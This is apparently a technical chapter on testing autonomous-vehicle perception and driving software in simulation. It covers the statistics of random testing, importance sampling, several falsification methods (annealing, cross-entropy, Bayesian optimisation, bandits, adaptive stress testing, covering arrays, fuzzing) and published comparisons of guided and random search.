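Once the checking runs have passed, the next tests should be random. A program draws each scenario from a fixed probability distribution over the scenario parameters, regardless of earlier results. It doesn't use the score, so a badly scaled score can't affect which scenarios it chooses. Random tests also measure how often the system fails and provide the baseline that a falsifier has to beat. Corso and colleagues describe random search as the naive approach and warn that it can become intractable when counterexamples are rare. An engineer can calculate in advance how rare failures must be for a given number of random runs to be likely to miss them.

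### What a given number of runs can show

If $k$ of $n$ independent random runs from the same distribution fail, $k/n$ is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under that distribution. Over many repetitions of the whole test, the estimates would average to the true rate. For this to hold, the engineer has to fix $n$ beforehand. If the true rate is 1%, an engineer who stops at the first failure and divides one by the number of runs will report 4.7% on average.

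If a failure has probability $p$ in each run, a single run misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

A hypothetical taxiing aircraft has three defects. Darkness makes it leave the runway in 1 run out of 10, a runway marking in 1 out of 145, and glare from wet tarmac in 1 out of 2,000. The marking rate is the average that Chakraborty and Bansal report for random simulation of TaxiNet, and the other two are invented. The table gives the chance of finding each defect at least once.

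| Cause | Rate | 100 runs | 500 runs | 1,000 runs | 6,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Runway marking | 1 in 145 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Glare | 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 22% | 39% | 95% |
| Simulator time at 40 s a run | | 1.1 h | 5.6 h | 11.1 h | 67 h |

After 500 runs the engineer can expect about 50 failures from darkness and three or four from the marking, and will probably have none from glare. If each failing run has only one cause, the overall failure rate is 10.74%, and it would be 10.69% without the glare defect. The standard error of an estimate from 500 runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 1.4 percentage points, which is 28 times the 0.05-point difference between those rates. Reducing the standard error to the size of that difference would take about 380,000 runs.

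The overall failure rate is also a poor measure of progress. Repairing the darkness defect cuts it from 10.7% to 0.7%, but two of the three defects remain. Engineers should therefore record the likely cause of each failure as well as the number of failures.

A test without failures also gives information. The usual 95% bound is the failure rate at which $n$ clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening, so $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

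$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 500 clean runs, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. The same bound applies to any single defect the engineer specified beforehand, such as glare. In the example, the true rate of glare failures is 1 in 2,000, twelve times lower than the bound, so the engineer can't tell from 500 clean runs whether the glare defect exists.

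### Choosing the distribution

All these numbers depend on the distribution the scenarios are drawn from. Suppose the pedestrian-crossing software from the setup sheet has a defect that causes a collision in half of all scenes where the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon and the pedestrian wears orange. The scenario program draws the sun's height uniformly between 5 and 60 degrees and picks one of four clothing colours with equal probability. The sun is below 10 degrees in about 9% of scenes and the pedestrian wears orange in 25%, so the defect causes a collision in 1.1% of runs, or 1 in 88.

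A naturalistic distribution copies the frequencies of the real environment. If 3% of real crossings happen under such a low sun and 2% of pedestrians wear orange, independently of each other, the same defect causes a collision in 0.03% of runs, or 1 in 3,300. Uniform sampling finds this defect far sooner because it tests unusual conditions as often as common ones, but only naturalistic sampling measures how often the defect would cause a collision on the road.

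Constraints change the distribution too. The pedestrian program rejects about 62% of its random draws because the car and pedestrian would not meet. Anyone who reports the resulting failure rate should say that it is per near-certain collision course, not per crossing or per kilometre.

Random draws also leave gaps and clusters by chance. A low-discrepancy sequence spreads the scenarios more evenly because each new test tends to fall into a gap left by earlier ones. The Halton sequence, a common choice, uses a different prime base for each parameter. The value for test number $k$ is $k$ written in that base, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. The first values are 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4 in base 2, and 1/3, 2/3 and 1/9 in base 3. If base 2 sets the sun's height between 5° and 60° and base 3 sets the car's speed between 8 and 14 m/s, the first three tests are 32.5° with 10 m/s, 18.75°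 with 12 m/s, and 46.25° with 8.7 m/s.

Halton sampling works best with few parameters. With 13 parameters, the last two use the primes 37 and 41 as bases, and their values rise together for the first 36 tests, so those tests never combine a low value of one with a high value of the other. Software libraries offer scrambled versions that reorder the digits to break this pattern.

Halton points are not independent, so the formulas above hold for them only approximately. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, accepted the approximation and computed 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate in seven driving scenarios, each tested for 30 minutes in the CARLA simulator. By running five simulations in parallel, they completed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs and narrowed the intervals to 61% to 44% of their former width. Independent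 runs would give the same reduction, since the width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Increasing the number of random runs from 500 to 2,000 halves the interval around the estimated failure rate, but it doesn't mean the runs cover twice as much of the search space. The narrower interval gives a more precise estimate of the overall rate, which rare defects barely affect. The chance of finding the glare defect nearly triples with the same increase, from 22% to 63%.

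### How a falsifier differs

Unlike a random tester, a falsifier uses the scenarios and scores of earlier runs to choose the next scenario. By this definition, a Halton sequence is not a falsifier, because its tests are all fixed in advance.

Using earlier results to choose the next test helps when scores get worse as the tests get closer to the failure. Suppose a camera network fails only in a narrow band of sun heights that covers 1/2,000 of the range. Random testing needs 2,000 runs on average to hit the band. If the time for which the network misses the pedestrian rises steadily as the sun approaches the band from either side, a search that compares these times and keeps narrowing the range needs about 20 runs. If the network works perfectly up to the edge of the band, every score outside it is the same, so earlier results can't guide the search towards it.

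Camera systems can fail in either way, and engineers seldom know beforehand which to expect. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) argues that the robustness score may not always guide a search well, so a falsification tool should also explore the system's behaviour independently of it. Besides uniform sampling, the paper mentions Latin hypercube designs, which split each parameter's range into as many slices as there are tests and use each slice once.

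Because a falsifier steers towards failures, the share of its runs that fail doesn't estimate the system's failure rate, and the $3/n$ bound doesn't hold either. If a falsifier finds no failures in 500 runs, 400 of them may have been in one promising region of the scenario space, and those 400 give almost no information about the rest.

### Recovering a failure rate by weighting

Importance sampling deliberately draws more tests from conditions where failures are likely and then corrects for having done so. As before, $p(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ in the real environment, and $q(x)$ is the probability with which the test draws it. Each failing run counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ failures instead of one:

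$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x_i\ \text{fails}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

For example, suppose that 3% of real crossings happen under a low sun. An engineer who suspects low sun uses it in 60% of 500 tests and leaves everything else at its natural frequency. Of the 300 low-sun runs, 30 fail, and of the other 200 runs, two fail. The raw share of failures is 6.4%. The test drew low sun 20 times too often, so each failure there has a weight of 0.03/0.6 = 0.05. Each failure in other light has a weight of 0.97/0.4 = 2.425. The estimate is

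$$\frac{30\times 0.05 + 2\times 2.425}{500} = 1.27\%,$$

about a fifth of the raw share.

The two failures in ordinary light make up three quarters of this estimate. With one such failure instead of two, the estimate would be 0.8%, and with three it would be 1.8%. A test that concentrates on the suspected condition therefore measures the failure rate under that condition precisely but can leave the overall rate uncertain. Engineers can limit the problem by drawing a fixed share of scenarios from the natural distribution. If that share is 20%, $q(x)$ is never less than a fifth of $p(x)$, and no weight can exceed 5.

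For this method to work, the test must be able to draw every scenario that could fail in the real environment, or the estimate will be too low. The engineer must also know $q(x)$, which rules out a falsifier that picks each scenario by a fixed rule. Methods that draw from an explicit distribution and keep shifting it towards failures are allowed, such as the cross-entropy method, which the Stanford AI Lab post lists under importance sampling. A simple procedure is to let such a method adapt for a few hundred runs, freeze its distribution, and draw a fresh batch of scenarios for the estimate.

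Some failures are too rare for random testing to realistically find. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) describes an automatic braking system whose image-based obstacle detector must fail many times in a row before the car crashes. Random testing would need about $10^{40}$ simulations to produce one crash. The number would be the same for a detector that misses one frame in 10,000, independently, and must miss ten in a row. If a test raises the miss rate to one in two, a run of ten misses occurs about once in 1,024 attempts, and each resulting crash is given a weight of about $10^{-37}$ to correct for the higher miss rate.

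The paper reports that methods which learn one distribution over whole runs often fail to produce long sequences of errors. Its method trains a perception-error model on real images and adapts how the errors themselves are sampled. How rare failures are depends on how the errors are related. Consecutive camera frames look almost the same, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. Ten misses in a row may therefore be far more common than they would be if the errors were independent.

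### Studies in which random search did as well

In several published comparisons, guided search did not beat random testing, although it should when failures are rare and the score is informative.

In 2023, Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT, which uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), found violations of more requirements than random testing did. The system under test was TransFuser, which drives by camera and lidar and at the time ranked highest on CARLA's public leaderboard. MORLOT changed the weather and controlled a pedestrian and the car in front. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), running each method 20 times on each of three routes, for four hours each time. They found that the original comparison had detected collisions differently for the two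 methods. It used the simulator's collision sensors for MORLOT but the computed distance between objects for random testing, and that distance usually stayed just above zero even when the sensors registered a crash.

With the sensors switched on for both methods, the difference disappeared.

| Average violations in four hours | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
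| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Giamattei and colleagues give two reasons why MORLOT did no better. First, it stored what it learned in a table with one row per situation, and it described each situation by 19 quantities, many of them continuous. Almost every situation was therefore new, so MORLOT could rarely reuse what it had learned. Second, it always pursued the remaining requirement with the highest reward. After the easy violations, this was usually the requirement to avoid hitting fixed objects such as road signs. Neither method caused a collision of this kind in this experiment, so MORLOT spent the rest of its time trying to cause one.

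They then replaced the table with a neural network, which can generalise between similar situations, and gave it the single goal of causing a collision with the car in front. This version caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. The reward grew as the two cars came closer, so the network learned to steer the front car back towards the car under test. On the left turn, this raised the reward but rarely caused a crash.

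Other studies have measured how well a search covers the failing region. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, tested an industrial valet-parking system on a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The three parameters were the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. To map where the system fails, they first simulated a grid of 15,625 scenarios, which took about 43 hours. They then gave each method 2,000 runs and repeated this ten times. They measured coverage by the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure the method had found, so a smaller distance means better coverage.

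Under the broadest definition of failure, random testing scored 0.073 (lower is better), the genetic algorithm NSGA-II scored 0.231 and a particle-swarm method scored 0.106. Under the strictest definition, the scores were 0.272, 0.438 and 0.451, and the gap between random testing and NSGA-II was no longer statistically significant. Rewarding NSGA-II for diversity roughly halved its disadvantage on average, but it still didn't beat random testing. The results for a network that reads handwritten digits were similar.

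Sorokin and colleagues attribute the result to the goal of the search. Both guided methods look for Pareto-optimal scenarios, in which no score can improve without another getting worse. With two scores, such as distance to the pedestrian and speed at the closest point, the failing region is an area, but the Pareto-optimal scenarios lie along its edge. A more effective search therefore concentrates more of its runs along that edge. Random testing spreads its runs across the whole space, and 2,000 runs can cover a space of three parameters quite densely.

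The measure used here also favours random testing because it averages over all failing grid points, which gives larger failure regions more weight. In the runway example, glare causes only 0.5% of all failures, so a method that missed the glare defect entirely would score almost as well as one that found it.

A guided search can outperform other methods when its objective matches what the tester wants to find. *TESTNAV* (2026) also uses a Pareto search, but its task is to find the Pareto-optimal set, the best trade-offs between degrading a system's performance and keeping its input faithful to the original. Over ten random seeds, it recovered the full set up to 2.15 times sooner than the other methods that also recovered all of it. It had this advantage when the set was broad. It still had to evaluate between 36% and 89% of all configurations, so the space was small enough to test exhaustively.

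Random testing also does well when failures are common. This helps explain its success in the emergency-braking study by Akinwande and colleagues, where more than a third of the cells contained a failure. Their falsifier could also sample each cell densely because it used a fast substitute for the perception system. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) cites similar results from ordinary software, where random tests did at least as well as more sophisticated methods on container classes, the code that stores lists and other collections.

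### Rules for a fair comparison

Both methods must test the same software in the same scenario space, with the same ranges, constraints and failure detector. If one method may place a pedestrian anywhere and the other only on the pavement, the result reflects the difference in ranges rather than the difference between the methods. The MORLOT case shows that a single setting in the failure detector can decide the outcome. A simple check is to replay each method's failing scenarios through one common detector.

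Methods may also differ in the information they use. Yang and Ozay compared a black-box falsifier with their own algorithm, which uses equations for the vehicle's motion, and acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because the black-box tool was solving a harder problem. Such a comparison can still show how much the extra information helps, provided readers are told which method had it.

The budget should be measured in simulator time because runs differ in length. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) timed the complete guided process, including generating and filtering the maps, and gave random testing the same computing time. The random generator produced smaller maps that took less time to simulate, so it generally completed more runs. Limiting both methods to the same number of runs would have put random testing at a disadvantage.

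A comparison of search methods has to count all simulation, including preparation in a simpler simulator. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) reports a method that found a failure in 2,750 steps of a detailed simulator, compared with 44,800 for the baseline. But the method had first used 112,000 steps in a simplified simulator with part of the perception software turned off. It saves time overall only if a simplified step takes less than about 38% as long as a detailed one.

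Each method also needs enough runs to give a meaningful result. For each of 18 randomly generated problems, Yang and Ozay ran ten random simulations from the starting state their algorithm had chosen. In 15 of the problems, none of the ten runs failed. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so this is weak evidence that those failures are hard to find.

Several seeds are necessary because luck affects every search. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so changing it changes the search. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) deliberately chose requirements that simulated annealing, a common search method, falsified between 55% and 90% of the time, and ran 100 trials of each combination it tested. If you compared a search that succeeds 90% of the time with one that succeeds 55% of the time, using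 one seed each, the better search would come out ahead only about 40% of the time. Both would succeed or both would fail 54% of the time, and the worse one would win the remaining 6%.

Finally, a comparison should count distinct failure modes as well as failures. The neural-network version of MORLOT doubled the number of collisions on two routes, but most of these collisions happened in the same way: MORLOT drove the front car into an obstacle, leaving its tail sticking out into the lane, and TransFuser failed to avoid it. Random testing found the same weakness. One way to count modes reliably is to plant known faults in the software, as *Situation Coverage Testing* did with seven, and record how many each method detects. Planted faults may be easier or harder to trigger than natural ones, so this works best alongside a count of the natural failure modes.

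For the pedestrian crossing, comparing random testing with one falsifier over five seeds of 500 runs per method takes 5,000 runs, or about 56 hours at 40 seconds a run. That is reasonable for a team choosing a tool it will use for years, but far more than the 12 hours on the setup sheet. A single project can instead use the first 500 of its 1,000 search runs for random testing and the rest for a falsifier. The random runs provide a failure rate and most of the common failure modes, and the falsifier can start from the lowest-scoring of them.

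## Searching with the simulator alone

The simplest falsifiers treat the vehicle, its software and the simulator as one black box and choose each new scenario using only the scores of earlier ones. They need no equations of motion, so an engineer can attach them to almost any simulator, but their search depends entirely on the score.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, warn that a poor risk measure leads to scenarios that are either trivial for the vehicle or too rare to happen in the real world. One common measure is time to collision, the gap to the car in front divided by the closing speed. A car 20 m behind another has 4 seconds if it closes at 5 m/s and 2 seconds if it closes at 10 m/s. Time to collision therefore distinguishes two runs that distance alone would score the same. It is undefined when the following car is slower,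 so the program must substitute a fixed maximum, and all such runs get the same score.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing changes one scenario a little at a time and usually keeps the changes that lower the score.

1. Run a starting scenario and record its score.
2. Change one or more parameters by a small random amount and run the new scenario.
3. If the new score is lower, continue from the new scenario.
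4. If the new score is higher by $\Delta$, continue from the new scenario anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a number called the temperature.
5. Lower $T$ slightly and return to step 2, until a score is negative or the budget runs out.

The fourth step lets the search escape a local minimum, a scenario that scores lower than all its neighbours but still passes. At a temperature of 0.1, the search accepts a scenario whose score is worse by 0.05 in 61% of cases. At 0.01, it does so in 0.7% of cases, and from then on it can hardly escape. If the temperature falls too fast, the search gets stuck in the first local minimum it reaches.

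Where the score is flat, $\Delta$ is zero, so the search accepts every change and wanders at random. With many parameters, most small changes affect something irrelevant, and progress is slow. Each scenario also depends on the result of the previous one, so five computers can run five separate searches but can't make a single search five times faster.

Annealing suits continuous parameters, where it's clear what counts as a small change. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) point out that annealing, the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation all assume continuous ranges and don't naturally handle discrete parameters. Annealing can still change a discrete parameter, such as switching the vehicle from a van to a hatchback, but the score before the switch gives little indication of the score after it.

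### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method adjusts a probability distribution instead of a single scenario.

1. Choose a distribution over the scenario parameters, such as a uniform one.
2. Draw a batch of scenarios from it and run them all.
3. Keep the scenarios with the lowest scores, for example the best 10% to 30%.
4. Fit a new distribution to the scenarios kept.
5. Return to step 2 with the new distribution.

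The following example uses invented numbers. The only parameter is the sun's height, from 5 to 60 degrees, and the system fails when the sun is between 9.6 and 10.8 degrees. Each round has ten runs, and the search keeps the best three, shown in bold.

| Round 1: sun height | Score | Round 2: sun height | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8°** | **0.14** | 6° | 0.32 |
| **13°** | **0.11** | 8° | 0.14 |
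| **19°** | **0.26** | **10°** | **−0.04** |
| 24° | 0.35 | **11°** | **0.01** |
| 29° | 0.44 | **12°** | **0.06** |
| 33° | 0.47 | 14° | 0.16 |
| 38° | 0.50 | 15° | 0.18 |
| 41° | 0.55 | 16° | 0.20 |
| 47° | 0.58 | 18° | 0.24 |
| 52° | 0.61 | 21° | 0.29 |

The first round draws uniformly. Its best three scenarios have a mean of 13.3 degrees and a standard deviation of 4.5, so the second round draws from a normal distribution with those values and finds a counterexample at 10 degrees. The best three scenarios of the second round have a mean of 11 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.8, which the third round uses in turn. The chance that a single draw lands in the failing band is about 2% in the first round, 8% in the second and 36% in the third.

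The rapid narrowing is also the method's main weakness. If the system had a second failing band at 50 degrees, the third round would have almost no chance of reaching it. Engineers can slow the narrowing by averaging the old and new distributions. For example, weighting the new standard deviation at 70% and the old one at 30% gives 1.9 degrees instead of 0.8. They can also draw a fixed share of each batch, such as a fifth, from the original distribution.

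Many implementations fit each parameter separately, which loses information about combinations. Suppose a network misses the pedestrian when the car and trousers are both white or both blue. The best scenarios then have equal numbers of each colour for both the car and the trousers, so a search that fits the two separately draws mismatched colours half the time. Fitting them jointly avoids this but requires larger batches. If all scenarios in a batch score the same, the search chooses the "best" arbitrarily and narrows the distribution around them.

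The runs within a batch don't depend on each other, so the method works well when they are split across several computers. A version that stores a probability for each value, instead of a mean and standard deviation, also handles discrete parameters.

### Bayesian optimisation

When each run takes many minutes, it is worth using extra computation to choose which scenario to run. Bayesian optimisation does this with a statistical model of the score, usually a Gaussian process. For every untested scenario, the model gives a predicted score and a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty.

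1. Run a small set of well-spread scenarios, such as the first points of a Halton sequence.
2. Fit the model to all the scores so far.
3. Compute for many candidate scenarios the value $\mu(x)-\kappa\,\sigma(x)$, where $\mu$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\kappa$ is a constant, often about 2.
4. Run the candidate with the lowest value and return to step 2.

Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.30 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.40 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With $\kappa=2$, the values are 0.26 for A and 0.20 for B. The search runs B, which has a higher predicted score but a better chance of scoring far below its prediction.

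The model relies on an assumption about how smoothly the score changes from one scenario to the next. Elimelech and colleagues note that users often choose such assumptions for convenience, and that bad choices slow the search. These assumptions can fail badly for camera networks, since a detector may recognise a pedestrian at one sun height and miss them a degree lower. If the model assumes gradual change, the search will treat that narrow band of failures as already explored. Complex requirements cause a similar problem, because the score can change abruptly when a different part of the formula starts to determine it.

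Bayesian optimisation works best with up to about ten parameters. With more, the initial runs leave too much of the space uncertain. The standard Gaussian process also becomes slow to fit as results accumulate, because the fitting time is proportional to the cube of the number of runs. Fitting it to 1,000 runs takes about 1,000 times as much computation as fitting it to 100.

### Multi-armed bandits

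In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has to divide money between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines tried only a few times. Viswanadha and colleagues base a falsifier on this problem by cutting each parameter's range into equal buckets and treating each bucket as a machine.

1. Visit every bucket once.
2. For each bucket $j$, compute the share $\hat\mu_j$ of its runs that were counterexamples.
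3. Add a bonus that is larger for buckets with fewer visits:
$$Q_j=\hat\mu_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}},$$
where $t$ is the number of runs so far and $T_j$ is the number of visits to the bucket.
4. For each parameter, pick the bucket with the largest $Q_j$, breaking ties at random, and draw a value uniformly within it.
5. Run the scenario, update the counts and return to step 2.

After 100 runs, a bucket with 10 counterexamples in 40 visits has a value of 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73. A bucket with five visits and no counterexamples has a value of 1.36, so the search visits it next. With 20 visits and still no counterexamples, the second bucket's value would be 0.68 and the search would return to the first.

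The paper's explanation describes choosing the smallest $Q_j$, but the listed algorithm takes the largest, which is correct when counterexamples are the reward. The listing also sums the counterexamples in a bucket without dividing by the number of visits. In an implementation that follows the listing, the first term keeps growing and the bonus soon has no effect.

The method needs only a pass or fail result, so it works even when the score is flat. However, until it finds the first counterexample, every bucket has a share of zero and the search visits all buckets evenly. For a failure that occurs in 1 of 2,000 scenarios, it is no better than random testing for most of a typical budget. It also chooses each parameter's bucket separately, so it has the same trouble with combinations of parameters as a cross-entropy search that fits each parameter separately.

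### Reinforcement learning and adaptive stress testing

The searches described so far set all the parameters before the run starts. This becomes awkward when the falsifier controls a pedestrian's speed throughout a run, because ten decisions a second for five seconds make 50 parameters. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, a rule for choosing the next disturbance based on the current situation.

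Adaptive stress testing is a form of this that looks for likely failures:

1. Start a run and give the policy the current state, or the disturbances so far if the simulator hides its state.
2. Let the policy choose a disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed, and advance the simulator by one step.
3. Add the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the reward.
4. If the run ends without a failure, subtract a large penalty that grows with the distance by which the run missed one.
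5. After a batch of runs, adjust the policy so that disturbances followed by high rewards become more frequent, and repeat.

Written as one formula, with $a_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$ and $d$ for the closest distance to a failure, the reward is

$$R=\sum_t \log p(a_t)\;-\;\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run fails}\\ \alpha+\beta d & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the pedestrian's speed changes follow a normal distribution. One failure needs ten changes of one standard deviation each, and another needs a single change of three standard deviations. Without the constants they share, their rewards are −5 and −4.5. The policy therefore favours the single large change, which is about 1.6 times as likely as the ten smaller ones.

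Reinforcement learning suits behaviour that unfolds over time, but not fixed properties of a scene. The colour of a pedestrian's coat, for example, is chosen once, at the start of a run, so a policy can't adjust it later. Training usually takes thousands of runs, and the simulator must accept new commands during each run. A misleading reward can also lead to poor results, as it did for MORLOT on the left turn.

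Elimelech and colleagues explain that planning methods that build a run step by step suit "always" requirements, because a run breaks these at a definite moment. They are poorly suited to "eventually" requirements, because an unfinished run that has not reached its goal may still reach it.

### Covering arrays

Colours, car models and clothing have no slope to follow, but an engineer can test their combinations systematically. Five parameters with four values each give $4^5$ = 1,024 combinations. If a failure depends on only two of the parameters, testing every pair of values at least once will find it. A list of tests that does this is called a covering array of strength two, and here 16 tests are enough. Each group of digits below is one test, and each digit is the value of one parameter.

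```
11111   12234   13342   14423
21222   22143   23431   24314
31333   32412   33124   34241
41444   42321   43213   44132
```

The five parameters form ten pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 combinations. Each test covers ten of them, so at least 16 tests are needed to cover them all. In this list, each combination appears exactly once. Sixteen random tests would cover about 64% of them on average.

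Suppose the first digit is the pedestrian's clothing, with 4 for orange, and the fourth is the sun's height, with 1 for the lowest band. If orange clothing under a low sun is enough to cause a collision, test 43213 will reveal it. If the collision also requires a van behind the pedestrian, and a van is value 4 of the third parameter, the array misses it because that test has value 2 there. An array of strength three would find the failure because it contains every combination of three values, but it needs at least 64 tests.

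Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, cite evidence that testing combinations of two to four inputs reveals more than 90% of software failures. That evidence comes from software in general, and a vision network may respond to more complicated combinations, so Tuncali and colleagues recommend adding other tests. An array can also include only a few values of each continuous parameter, so the tests can miss a failure between two of those values.

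### Sim-ATAV: arrays followed by annealing

Tuncali and colleagues built Sim-ATAV, a test framework that uses a covering array to choose the discrete parameters and simulated annealing to refine the continuous ones. Their 2018 experiment used SqueezeDet, a small object detector, on images from the Webots simulator. A simple controller with a camera as its only sensor drove at constant throttle, braked fully when it predicted a collision, and also steered away if the collision was close.

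The car drove down a one-way street between parked cars, with another car stopped ahead at a crossing. A pedestrian stepped out between two vehicles, crossed in front of the car and then turned back. The scenario had 13 discrete parameters, mostly colours and car models, and three continuous ones: the starting positions of two cars and the pedestrian's speed. With each continuous range reduced to four values, there were about 31 billion combinations. An array of 47 tests contained all 2,562 pairs of values.

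Collisions were easy to find with this controller, so the search looked for borderline cases in which the car only just hit something or only just missed it. Its objective was the robustness closest to zero, whether positive or negative. Tuncali and colleagues compared three strategies, with 20 trials of 200 runs for each:

- uniformly random values for all 16 parameters
- the 47 array tests, then 153 runs with random continuous values, keeping the discrete values of the most promising array tests
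- the same 47 array tests, then 153 runs of annealing on the continuous values.

On average, the array with annealing came closest to zero, followed by the array with random values and then purely random testing. In one case, the network failed to detect a white car ahead during an array test, but the controller steered around it. Annealing changed only the continuous parameters and turned the near miss into a rear-end collision.

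The result supports refining promising tests but gives little evidence about the value of covering every pair. For any two parameters with five values each, 200 random tests have only about a 1 in 3,500 chance of missing a particular combination, so the random strategy also tested practically all pairs. The other two strategies probably did better because they spent their last 153 runs near the best tests. An additional strategy that refined the best of 47 random tests would have separated the effect of refinement from the effect of covering every pair.

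In 2019, Tuncali and colleagues used the same approach for the pedestrian who steps out in front of a parked car. Their array of 195 tests covered every combination of three values for the car's speed, its lane position, the pedestrian's speed and the parked car's model, and every pair for the remaining parameters. For each requirement, they then used annealing for up to 300 more runs, starting from the passing tests with the lowest robustness.

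| Requirement | Failures in 195 array tests | Further failures from annealing |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| Timely detection | 65 | 8 |
| No collision shortly after a perception fault | 67 | 12 |

The experiment had no random baseline. About a third of the array tests ended in a collision, so if random scenarios fail about as often, 300 of them would have produced around 100 collisions, compared with the five that annealing found. Annealing had the harder task of turning passing scenarios into failures, and for the collision rule it started from only seven. Still, when a third of all tests fail, searching for more failures is a poor use of simulator time. Annealing is more useful for rare failures, such as those in the third scenario, where two cars turning left were unlikely to collide and the target was uncomfortable braking instead. It took 232 runs to find a case in which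 the car released its brakes three times within about 0.4 seconds.

### The orange car and the traffic cones

In the traffic-cone failure found with VerifAI, a neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car under test followed its lane with a conventional line detector, while the network, based on SqueezeDet, estimated the distance to the cones. The car began to change lanes once the estimate fell below 15 m, so failing to detect the cones delayed the change. The car had to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot the new lane.

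Dreossi and colleagues report that samplers guided by robustness found such scenes efficiently. They don't say how many runs this took or how random sampling did on the same scenario, so the case shows that guided search can find the failure, but not that it does so sooner than random sampling. They also observe that guided samplers quickly produce similar counterexamples, while samplers that ignore robustness produce more varied ones.

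### Samplers, parallel runs and several requirements

Viswanadha and colleagues tested that difference in 2021 by running Halton sampling, the cross-entropy method and the bandit search on their seven CARLA scenarios, with five simulators in parallel. Each run lasted up to about 30 seconds of simulated time. The requirement was that the test car's centre stay at least 5 m from the centre of every other vehicle.

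The cross-entropy method found the most counterexamples, the bandit search slightly fewer, and Halton sampling the fewest. The cross-entropy runs were concentrated in a small part of the scenario space, while the bandit search spread more widely. The bandit search is therefore a reasonable choice when the engineer wants many failures without missing whole regions.

The violation counts are hard to interpret as accident counts. Two cars passing normally in neighbouring 3.5 m lanes have their centres 3.5 m apart, which the requirement treats as a violation. The requirement also concerns only distances between vehicles, so a counterexample doesn't show whether perception was at fault.

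In a further experiment, five other vehicles drove into a four-way intersection, and the test car had five requirements, one for staying 5 m away from each vehicle. The bandit search recorded which requirements each run broke. It compared the counterexamples using a ranking of the requirements, called a rulebook, and kept only those for which no other run was worse. For example, if avoiding the first vehicle ranks above avoiding the second, a run that breaks only the first requirement is worse than one that breaks only the second.

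| Ranking of the five requirements | Broken, one simulator | Broken, five simulators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| Full or partial | 4 | 5 |

The cross-entropy method found no counterexamples when the five requirements were merged into one that failed only if all five did. The merged rule's score is the largest of the five margins, so a run that brings four vehicles dangerously close and leaves the fifth 40 m away scores 35 m, the same as a run in which every vehicle stays 40 m away. Recording each requirement separately rewards partial progress. A difference of one requirement between rankings could easily be luck, but this difference in scoring explains why the merged rule did worse.

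### Fuzzing guided by perception errors

Fuzzing is a software-testing method that makes random changes to an input and keeps the changes that produce something new. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied it to version 7.0 of Apollo in the LGSVL simulator:

1. Put ten scenes into a queue, each with one random obstacle.
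2. Take the first scene and make one random change: add, remove, move or rotate an obstacle, swap two of them, or change an obstacle's speed.
3. Run the new scene for five seconds and compare Apollo's list of obstacles with the simulator's.
4. If the new scene does better than the old one on the chosen guide, put it at the back of the queue. Otherwise put the old scene back.
5. Repeat until the limit on runs.

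The first guide counts the neurons that are active in the new scene but were inactive in the old one. This requires access to the network's internal values, so the system is no longer a fully black box. The second guide is the average number of obstacles that Apollo misses, which requires only Apollo's output. Obstacles were mostly on the car's left in scenes found with the first guide, and more widely spread in those found with the second.

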